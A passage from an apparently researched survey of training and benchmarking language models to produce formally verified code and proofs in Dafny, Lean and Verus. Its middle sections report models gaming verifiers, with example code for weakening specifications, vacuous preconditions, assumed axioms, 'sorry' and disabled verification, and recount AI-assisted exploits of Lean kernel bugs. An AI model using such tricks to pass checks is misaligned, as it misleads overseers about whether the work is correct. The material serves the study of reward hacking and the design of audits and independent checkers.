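A specialist that writes only proof annotations has no obvious way to help repair Python code, though it may have left the main model more of its turns for the repair. The two runs also started from different checkpoints, which may also explain some of the gain. The reward gave more weight to the repair than to the proof, with a bonus of 3 for resolving the issue according to the project's tests and 2 for a complete proof. The researchers chose this ratio because the model could already finish most of the proofs. Because the reward weighted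 the tests so heavily, the gain is not evidence that proof training improves ordinary coding.

Yan and colleagues also gave their trained model Dafny versions of six typical Python bugs and asked it to write specifications. In three cases, the verifier rejected the buggy code because it did not meet the model's specification. In the other three, the verifier accepted the code. This suggests that such models could help expose hidden assumptions in code, but six hand-picked examples can't show how often this would work.

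### When the pass rate misleads

Yan and colleagues ask the model to write a specification for given code, so the model can make its own task easier. Their experiment measures how much it does this. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples, then trained it with one of two rewards. One was for valid syntax and successful verification. The other also rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a specification had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and its postconditions had to imply the reference's postconditions. The Dafny verifier checked both conditions.

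| Model and training | Verifies | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, fine-tuning only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion, reward for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion, reward for strength added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion, reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion, reward for strength added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

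With the simple reward, the smallest model's specifications verified as often as those of a model 28 times its size. Both had learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove. For a program that finds a character in a grid, one such model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate lies between −1 and the size of the grid. With the strength reward, the model's specification guaranteed that the cell at those coordinates contains the character. It also covered the case where the character is absent, which the reference omitted.

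With the strength reward, somewhat fewer programs verify, but the specifications are much better. The difference between 37.3% and 55.3% is about 92 of the 512 test programs. The method needs a reference specification for every program, though, and one written by another model may not be a reliable standard. The gains were also much smaller on 300 harder programs that chain several functions together, where the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 8.3% after fine-tuning to 14.0% after reinforcement learning.

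Tan found a related problem in tasks whose specifications the model could not change. In his first run, he trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for competition-style exercises, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because of the partial credit, an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of attempts succeeded.

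Many of the verified programs Tan read were trivial. One exercise required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Other exercises included a helper function that already computed the answer. Tan examined only five logged tasks at each checkpoint, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from weak specifications.

### Runs that stalled

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the task description, and on whether it gave away the solution. About half passed. In a new run on the tasks that passed, held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps and then fell to 0.097 by step 150.

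The model's reward fell on the training tasks too, so it was not overfitting. Tan blames the scarcity of useful tasks. There were only 919 training tasks, many of them too hard for the model, so few groups of attempts contained both successes and failures. This explains slow progress better than it explains a collapse. Tan's setup, unlike many in reinforcement learning, also did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, which may have contributed.

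Ma and colleagues saw the same shortage of successes with smaller models. On SWE-Proof repair, none of their models with 14 billion parameters or fewer verified more than two of the 58 held-out tasks at any point in training, and all verified none by the end. Extending the largest of these runs to 120 steps didn't help. Partial credit can rank failed attempts, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will reach a complete proof.

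They also tried the older type of algorithm, in which a second network estimates the expected reward. The training reward rose while the held-out success rate fell. By their account, the second network learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to recognise from a program's text, rather than the progress of the proof. The main model then learned to avoid penalties without getting better at proving.

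Yan and colleagues had trouble keeping their model's attempts varied, so they added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many possible outputs. With the bonus, training collapsed after about 100 steps, and the share of outputs that continued past the end of the program rose from 1% to about 80%. They kept the bonus and used models from before the collapse. Without the bonus, reinforcement learning improved the model's typical attempt, but its best attempt out of many was no better than after fine-tuning. The best attempt matters when users generate many attempts and keep one that passes verification.

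### Learning to use the verifier's errors

For his next run, Tan gave the model the verifier's errors after each failure and allowed up to four attempts. He also switched to a 30-billion-parameter model. A first-attempt success earned 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the final average reward of the earlier single-attempt run, which used a smaller model.

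Much of the early improvement came from the model learning to answer in valid JSON, the format the task required. The share of answers that were not valid JSON fell from about 70% early on to 1% or 2% by the end. The share of programs that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%.

The model hardly learned to repair its proofs. Of 800 logged training episodes, 242 produced a verified program on the first attempt and only 14 did so after a failure. In more than half of the 558 that began with a failure, the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty program. The reward may have encouraged this, since it gave 0.1 to a program that compiled without verifying and nothing to one that didn't compile.

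Ma and colleagues got a much better result. On SWE-Proof code generation, their model recovered from 28% of failed first submissions early in training and 89% late in training. For Dafny code generation, the figure rose from 38% to 54%. Their model had 20 turns and was given the whole conversation, whereas Tan's had four turns and was given only its latest attempt and the resulting errors. They also rewarded each additional obligation proved. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither project tested them separately.

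In the second half of his thesis, Tan leaves the model's parameters unchanged and improves the search for a proof. His system splits a difficult claim into smaller ones, has the model prove each separately, splits again where necessary, and has Lean check the assembled result. On a pilot set, the full system solved 69.2% of tasks, compared with 46.2% when the model simply revised its answer after each error. Those rates match 9 and 6 successes out of 13, so the set may have been very small. On a larger benchmark, the system solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had left unsolved. Search and training can be combined, since any proof the search finds could become a training example.

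### Small models, short programs and ready-made specifications

The trained models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, partly because of cost. Each of the 35-billion-parameter runs by Ma and colleagues took about a week on 32 GPUs. It is uncertain whether a much stronger model would gain as much. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% of the DafnyBench code-generation tasks under the same conditions, leaving only three of 124 programs to improve on. It also verified 95.4% of the repair tasks, compared with 76.7% for the trained model. Testing the training on a model that strong would require harder tasks.

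The programs are also short. Even the reference programs in SWE-Proof average 146 lines, including specifications, while seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. The results on chained functions suggest that combining even a few components makes the problem much harder. None of the experiments trains a model to repair a proof after the software changes, as the seL4 team had to.

Finally, someone had to supply the specifications. Ma and colleagues check that a model leaves the specification unchanged, but not whether the specification was worth meeting. Tan's filter rejected 149 of 443 tasks from DafnyBench as too easy, unfaithful to the description or too revealing. Those ratings are one model's judgement, but they suggest that some of the verified programs in the DafnyBench results prove little. Yan and colleagues train models to write specifications for existing code, so a bug in the code can end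 up in the specification as intended behaviour. None of the three projects trained a model to work out from a user's request what the program should guarantee.

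## Ways to satisfy a verifier without doing the task

A model that cannot finish a proof can change what has to be proved, or keep the verifier from checking it. In the Dafny example below, the method should return the largest element of an array but returns the first.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
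{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that rules out empty arrays. The first postcondition is that no element exceeds the result, and the second is that the result occurs in the array. Dafny rejects the method because the first postcondition is false for an array such as [1, 2]. Several small edits would make Dafny accept the method even though it still returns the first element.

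### Edits that get the wrong program accepted

The model can weaken the postcondition it cannot prove:

```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < 1 ==> a[i] <= m
```

This looks much like the original line, but it compares the result with only one element. A harder version to spot leaves the postcondition alone and changes the meaning of a name in it. Suppose the postcondition were `IsLargest(a, m)` and the model supplied this definition:

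```
predicate IsLargest(a: array<int>, m: int) { true }
```

If every answer satisfies a specification, passing the verifier doesn't show that a model did the task. Proof assistants have the same weakness. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine the natural numbers in Lean and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Strengthening the precondition also works:

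```
requires a.Length > 0 && a.Length < 0
```

A faulty method can pass verification if no array satisfies its precondition, because nothing remains to be proved. Dafny checks the precondition at every call, so a verified caller would expose the trick, but a stand-alone exercise has no callers. A less obvious version requires the array to have exactly one element, for which the faulty method happens to be correct.

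The model can also leave the specification intact and assume the difficult claim:

```
m := a[0];
assume {:axiom} forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m;
```

Dafny treats the assumed statement as a fact from that line onwards. In a proof assistant, the equivalents are an admitted gap and an added axiom. Both of these Lean theorems claim that any two natural numbers are equal:

```
theorem all_equal (m n : Nat) : m = n := by sorry

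axiom shortcut : False
theorem all_equal' (m n : Nat) : m = n := shortcut.elim
```

A model can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. It can also add an axiom that declares a contradiction to be true, which makes every statement provable. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, including a special one that marks a use of `sorry`, so a reviewer who checks this list will catch both.

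Finally, the model can tell the verifier to skip the method:

```
method {:verify false} Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
```

Dafny no longer checks the body, but callers can still rely on the postconditions.

Banning all these constructs would be too crude, because some have legitimate uses, such as describing outside code that the verifier cannot inspect. The audit that Ma and colleagues run during training therefore penalises only the constructs that the model added, not those the task's author wrote.

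### How often models do this

The rate depends heavily on who writes the specification. Figures from Yan and colleagues allow a rough estimate for models that write their own. Subtracting the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference from the share that verified gives a lower bound on how many accepted specifications fell short of the reference.

| Training | Accepted specifications that fell short, 0.5-billion model | Same, 14-billion model |
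|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | at least 46% | at least 46% |
| Reward for verifying | at least 78% | at least 60% |
| Reward for strength added | at least 54% | at least 36% |

Rewarding verification alone made the problem worse in both models. The measure is imperfect because a specification can fall short of the reference just by leaving out something unnecessary that the reference demands. Ma and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, by Zeng and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, as finding weakened specifications when models write both the specifications and the code.

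When the specification is fixed, the best figures are the audit failure rates described earlier. These rates count altered specifications and claims assumed without proof together. They are weak evidence of intent, because a model that retypes a whole file can drop a clause by accident.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All the edits above leave traces in the text that an audit can look for. But a proof that exploits a bug in the checker may contain no suspicious axiom or missing step.

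The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who co-authored a verified proof checker called Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that contained no `sorry`. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof.

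Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. This chronology comes from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which skybrian quoted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug involved inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their values. In outline, the exploit had this shape:

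```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) : Type where
  | wrap : α → Box α n

inductive Tree : Type where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree bad → Tree
```

`Box` takes a number `n` that its contents never use. `Tree` is defined using `Box Tree bad`, a `Box` that contains trees and has `bad` in place of `n`. The kernel replaced `Box Tree bad` with an auxiliary type, a copy of `Box` with `Tree` filled in. `bad` did not appear in the copy because `n` is unused. The kernel checked only the copy, so `bad` could be a meaningless expression instead of a number.

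According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the exploit used this gap to treat a value of one structure as a value of an unrelated one, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but the exploit used metaprogramming (code that runs while Lean processes a file) to send the definition to the kernel directly.

The bug was serious because it also defeated comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. Comparator processes the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and has the kernel check the exported proof. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before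 4.32.2 as affected.

The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but a different bug made it accept the meaningless expression there. nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code.

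This was one of several bugs found that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another, which did not affect comparator, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. By 10 August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed fixes for five soundness bugs (bugs that let a false proof through) and a possible sixth. The five included Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of the five could get a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

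Lean 4.33.0 still contained at least one more soundness bug. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a proof of `False` that the official kernel accepted in that release. The kernel accepted the proof again when it replayed the exported version, so running the same checker twice would not have caught the error.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that code outside the kernel can also be a weak point. The security firm used a bug in Lean's text-handling code to make Lean 4.33.1 display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. It found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the Lean and nanoda reports might have come close together because models are now strong enough to find such bugs.

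### Re-checking a 17-million-line proof

The usual defense against checker bugs is to check the same proof with several independently written programs. The largest public test of this defense came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the news site Enter.co, he had worked on the problem for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, about 85 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Enter.co quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the proof is very probably correct but that no human understands it yet.

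In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day after the release. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. Their statement and a log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describe checks against most of the tricks above.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
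| The proof establishes a different theorem | Two tools compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | The statements match |
| The proof uses an extra axiom or `sorry` | Lean listed the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The source files run malicious code | Checkers read an exported copy that contains no runnable code | Several checkers accepted it |
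| The official kernel has a bug | Independently written kernels checked the export | nanoda and con-leche accepted it |

The proof's export is a 62-gigabyte file, and the checks were quick for a proof of that size. nanoda took 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, whose model also helped with the proof. That overlap might worry a sceptic, but he published the files and instructions for repeating the checks, and the communities say that dozens of people compiled the proof and reproduced the same export.

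Successful compilation alone would have been weak evidence, because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, the version that displayed check marks beside the false Fermat proof. The independent kernels provide much better evidence. The strongest may come from con-leche and another checker, con-ron. According to the communities, both have a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

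The accounts differ on whether the official kernel had finished checking the export. The joint statement of 21 November says it had, but Enter.co reports that two runs with it were unfinished on 22 November. It may have finished on someone else's machine. Sutherland had already replayed all 175,187 of the proof's files through the kernel one by one without a rejection. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean could not check the export because they did not support one of its inductive types, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it.

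### Whether a checked proof removes the need to trust its author

In a talk, de Moura (2025) argued that users do not need to trust Lean's checker, because they can export a proof and run other checkers or write their own. If so, it should not matter whether a proof comes from an honest mathematician or a model trained to get past the checker.

The argument is strong but incomplete for the checker itself. An additional kernel helps only if its bugs differ from those of the others, and lean4lean shows how copied code can give kernels the same bugs. The Collatz exploit shows that one proof can combine bugs from two separately written kernels. A proof that a checker is correct gives stronger assurance, but the compiler and hardware used to run the checker must still be trusted unless the proof covers them too.

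*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* presents both sides of a $256 bet between its authors. Max, who works on security and formal methods, bets that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from Lean experts. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that developers are starting to use Lean as a source of rewards. He adds that it's unclear whether all the soundness bugs OpenAI reported to Lean's developers came from deliberate searches, or whether models found some while trying to earn rewards.

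Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating. He bets against Max because an exported proof cannot run code on the reviewer's machine, so experts can safely examine it in many ways. The false Collatz proof failed one simple test of this kind, because Lean rejected its malformed definition when it was written out as ordinary source code. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof. At seventeen million lines, the Riemann proof could easily contain one, so it depends more on its independent checkers than a short proof would.

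Some risks remain even with a perfect checker. Lean source files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, including code that alters files on disk. A user who opens a model's proof outside a sandbox is therefore trusting the model not to harm the computer, whether or not the theorem is true.

The defence also depends on having a proof to export. Dafny and Verus normally accept a logic solver's answer and do not produce a complete proof that a second program could check. Most of the training experiments described earlier used Dafny or a similar verifier, so their results depend on the verifier and solver being correct. Running a second solver could catch some errors, but not a mistake in how Dafny turns the program into proof obligations.

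For software, the largest remaining risk is the specification. The Riemann Hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean, and experts had vetted the Mathlib definition before Alpöge's proof appeared. A typical SWE-Proof specification has four preconditions and eight postconditions and refers to concepts specific to one project. A reviewer has to check all of these and the definitions they depend on. Comparator can detect that a model has changed a trusted specification, but if the model wrote the original, there is no trusted version to compare with.

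## Benchmarks of proof writing and verified code generation

Most benchmarks of verified code generation supply the specification, so the model only has to write a program and a proof that the verifier accepts. Scores have risen quickly since 2024, but they depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose and which tools they gave the model.

### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents the largest collection, with 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). The term "vericoding" is meant to contrast with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal request and nobody proves anything about the code.

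The researchers adapted many of the specifications from other sources, including older verification benchmarks, Python programming exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Language models turned the informal sources into formal specifications and translated specifications between verification languages, revising each translation until it compiled. A model then compared the translations with their sources, and the researchers inspected a random sample by hand. After these checks, 10,868 specifications remained for the experiments.

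One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. In Lean, it looks roughly like this:

```
def addBits (x y : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem addBits_correct (x y : List Int)
    (hx : IsBits x) (hy : IsBits y) :
    IsBits (addBits x y) ∧
    value (addBits x y) = value x + value y := by sorry
```

The theorem is the specification. It states that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output does too, and its value is the sum of theirs. The model replaces the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof, and it may add helper functions and lemmas. If the verifier rejects the result, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to five attempts in all (ten on the big-number arithmetic tasks). A filter rejects known tricks such as leaving a `sorry` in place.

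| | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually cite success rates of 82%, 44% and 27% for this benchmark, but no single model achieved them. These rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The Lean figure also excludes about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38%.

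The averages hide large differences between sources, so a different mix of tasks would have produced different averages. In Dafny, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 90.7% of the tasks from one older benchmark, but only 14.5% of those on big-number arithmetic. In a sample of successful solutions, the researchers judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated, so some solutions proved less than the original task required.

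Bursuc and colleagues found that models easily wrote the code and struggled mainly with the proofs. The original DafnyBench tests only the proofs, by giving the model 782 Dafny programs with the proof annotations removed and asking it to restore them. The best score in June 2024 was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. When Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%, and 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model. The often-quoted rise from 68% to 96% therefore compares one model with a group. The rise between single models, from 68% to 89% in just over a year, is still large. Claude Opus 4.7 scored even higher in the training experiments described earlier, so DafnyBench can no longer distinguish well between leading models.

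### The same algorithms in three languages

The vericoding scores don't measure how much harder Lean is than Dafny, because the tasks differ between languages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this difference by using specifications for 77 textbook algorithms that have the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications by hand. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved that each clause of the specification could be satisfied and that dropping any clause would allow unintended behaviour.

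Many of these algorithms depend on properties of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, stores sorted data and stays balanced by colouring its nodes. Inserting an item may require rotating a few nodes, and proving that one rotation keeps the items in order is fairly easy. Proving the whole insertion correct also requires showing that every path down the tree still contains the same number of black nodes. Such proofs often need ghost state, which is a set of variables that exist only for the proof, such as a record of the nodes a graph search has visited.

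A second model checks each verified program to see whether it implements the requested algorithm. This check catches cheating, such as assuming a contradiction, but it also rejects programs that were verified without cheating but use a simpler method than the one requested. The table gives the number of successes out of 77 before and after the check.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 43 | 20 | 7 |
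| Gemini 3 Flash, after the check | 31 (40.3%) | 19 (24.7%) | 6 (7.8%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted by the verifier | 38 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, after the check | 33 (42.9%) | 9 (11.7%) | 9 (11.7%) |

Half of GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean programs that passed the verifier failed the check. Both models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures but poorly on graph algorithms and advanced data structures.

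Gemini's errors differed by language. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax errors within a few rounds and could then work on invariants and assertions. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds of repair, probably because Verus programs must satisfy both Rust's rules and the verifier's, and because models' training data contains little Verus code. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist, and when it found real ones, it often failed to apply them correctly.

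### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Zhao and colleagues contrast their results with the vericoding benchmark's success rates of over 80% in Dafny and over 40% in Verus. Much of that contrast arises because those rates combine the results of nine models and are compared with the results of one. The best single model in the vericoding tests solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks. The two benchmarks also define success differently, since Bursuc and colleagues accept any program that meets the specification without cheating, even if it uses a simpler algorithm. Under that rule, Gemini's Dafny score on AlgoVeri would be between 40.3% and 55.8%, depending on how many of the rejected programs cheated, which is 12 to 27 points below the best single vericoding model. In Verus, the gap is about 5 points, which could be chance with only 77 tasks. In Lean, the vericoding figure of 17.9% is within the corresponding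 range for GPT-5.3 Codex.

Task difficulty is the most likely explanation for the remaining gap in Dafny. Most vericoding tasks require only a single function, and success on them varies widely by source. Specification quality probably contributes too. A translated specification that has lost a condition is usually easier to meet, whereas the AlgoVeri specifications were written to require full correctness.

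The number of attempts has the opposite effect. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds of revision, so a limit of five attempts would have widened the gap. Repair helped weaker models less. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds, and fresh attempts worked about as well as repairs for the same total number of generations. Ten separate runs of 15 rounds raised its score in Lean from 7.0% to 14.3%, higher than either commercial model scored in its single run.

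Solver automation helps explain Dafny's lead over Lean in both benchmarks. Verus also uses a solver, but a model writing Verus must prove that fixed-size integers do not overflow. Dafny avoids this because its integers have no size limit, and its programmers also do not manage memory. Zhao and colleagues concede that using the same specifications for all three languages may put Lean at a disadvantage, because some are not written in the style that suits it.

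### Better tools and longer runs

Low scores in Lean depended largely on how researchers ran the models. In a May 2026 master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao tested newer models on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. With the original procedure and no reasoning before each answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5% in 2025.

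Yao then let the model reason before answering, kept the full conversation from one attempt to the next, and added a tool for searching Mathlib. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. Extra submissions don't explain the rise to 60.3%, because the model spent most of its first ten calls searching and submitted only about 3.5 proofs on tasks that took all ten. Yao made all three changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Models often invented lemma names on AlgoVeri, and a search tool should reduce that error, so AlgoVeri's Lean scores may also understate what models could do.

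GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 tasks on big-number arithmetic after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50, so a short test can greatly understate what a model can solve. Yao suggests that the model may commit to one strategy early and need many turns to abandon it. Tree search could help because it keeps several strategies open and chooses which to extend. In Yao's designs, a parent agent proposes strategies and subagents try them.

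| Method (GPT-5.4, 50 calls) | All 423 tasks | Big-number tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working without interruption | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| Search over partial proofs | 67.8% | 32.3% |
| Search over agents' full histories, final version | 88.2% | 72.6% |

The search over partial proofs did poorly because each new subagent received the unfinished proof but not the record of what others had looked up and tried, so it spent most of its five turns repeating their searches. Keeping the full histories recovered most of the loss. On the big-number tasks, the final version was slightly ahead of the single agent for the first 20 calls but fell behind after that. Smaller models are still far from solving every task. GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0% as a single agent with 50 calls.

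The digit-addition task illustrates a weakness in the 95% figure. In Lean, a model can convert both lists to ordinary numbers, add those, and convert the result back. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in an attempt that Yao reproduces. Such a program meets the specification and would count as a success, but it skips the digit-by-digit arithmetic the task was meant to test. The Dafny and Verus versions partly prevent this shortcut by marking the conversion as usable only in specifications.

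### Whole repositories

The newest results, from August 2026, cover larger programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 real software repositories into multi-module Lean projects. Thirteen came from projects already written in a verification language and 30 from popular Python libraries. They contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove, with about 63 specifications per repository.

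The specifications constrain how functions work together. In a small banking example, one specification requires that if an account does not exist, creating it gives it a balance of zero. This specification involves three functions, and a change to any of them can break the proof. The agent may choose its own implementation, so it can replace an algorithm that is hard to verify with a simpler one. But on harder repositories, agents often rewrote code in ways that broke finished proofs or stopped other modules from compiling.

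The best of the tested agents fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories, or 63%. Every agent failed on the same ten repositories, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. One missing proof fails the whole repository, so an agent with an independent 99% chance of proving each specification would complete a repository of average size only 53% of the time. Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because the strongest agent proved no specifications at all on the hardest repositories. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to agents proving each specification separately when they needed to build a library of lemmas that many proofs could share.

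### A 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team of AI agents built such a library while formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion tokens of output.

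Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University that stores every theorem statement in a shared graph showing which results depend on which. An agent could prove one statement from the statements it depended on without understanding the rest. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it began, which caught several false ones early. People set some priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal.

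Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, puts the proof at about 10.5 million lines without generated boilerplate. These are divided among 29,511 theorems and 533,000 supporting lemmas, an average of under 20 lines per statement. The agents succeeded by breaking a huge proof into small pieces that fit together, which large verified software also requires. An earlier AI-assisted proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions took two weeks and came to over 200,000 lines, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. The original seL4 proof was about the same length as the sphere-packing proof.

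Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled the proof and ran the standard checking tool on it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the proof adds nothing to the mathematics but shows how much AI can now formalise. He found it takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, and it will not be accepted into Mathlib in its present form. The outlet estimates that the output tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's public price, though Anthropic's own cost was probably different.

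### Why mathematics may not predict software

The Fermat agents had a published proof to follow, along with Mathlib and files from two existing human projects. Few programs come with a written argument for why they work, so whoever verifies one has to discover its invariants. This difference matters less given the later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, since no accepted proof existed to translate. But a large library of formal mathematics was still available for that work, and software has nothing comparable.

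Programs also change memory as they run, and the order of the changes matters. Unlike a mathematical object, which stays the same throughout a proof, an array may hold different values on each pass through a loop, and the proof has to track them. Zhao and colleagues give this and the need to prove that programs finish as reasons why methods that succeed in competition mathematics may not transfer easily.

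People also had less specification to review for the Fermat proof than they would for a Vero repository, because only the proof's final statement had to express what they meant. If an agent had stated an intermediate theorem too weakly, the proof might have stalled, but the mistake would not have made the kernel accept a false conclusion. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), a paper about the platform, people check the goal, the definitions it depends on and the main milestones, while agents add the other theorems freely. For a Vero repository, people would have to review dozens of goals.

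Even so, the Fermat run is relevant to software because its agents overcame the failure that Ye and colleagues describe. A direct test would be to give agents a shared graph of lemmas and let them work for days on the ten repositories that no agent solved.

### What a high score leaves open

A model may have seen answers to benchmark tasks during training. DafnyBench draws on programs from GitHub, and the Python exercises behind many vericoding tasks have been public for years, often with solutions. Translating a task into Lean hides the finished proof but not the algorithm or the idea behind the proof. Ye and colleagues made sure that no Lean proof of a Vero task was directly available, but a model may have seen the original proofs for the repositories that came from Dafny, Verus or Rocq. AlgoVeri has a similar risk because it uses textbook algorithms.

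Contamination probably doesn't account for most of the recent gains. GPT-5.4 solved no more than a quarter of Yao's tasks without reasoning and needed dozens of calls for the rest, which would be unlikely if it had memorised the solutions. Familiarity with the algorithms could still have helped, and the best way to measure how much would be to test a model on private tasks written after its training.

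The tasks are also small and self-contained. Solutions to vericoding tasks are typically under 100 lines. Vero is closer to real software, but its agents work on moderately sized Lean versions of that software. A proof about the Lean version of a Python library doesn't cover the Python code that people run. None of these tests measures whether an agent can keep a proof working through years of changes by other programmers.

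Finally, every model in these tests started with a specification that someone had already written and cleaned up. Even published specifications contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of those in VERINA, another Lean benchmark. Vero lets agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference code violates it, and these proofs exposed several errors that its human reviewers had missed. A team that wants to verify its own software has to write and check the specifications first, and the benchmark scores don't measure that work.

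## Can models write the specifications?

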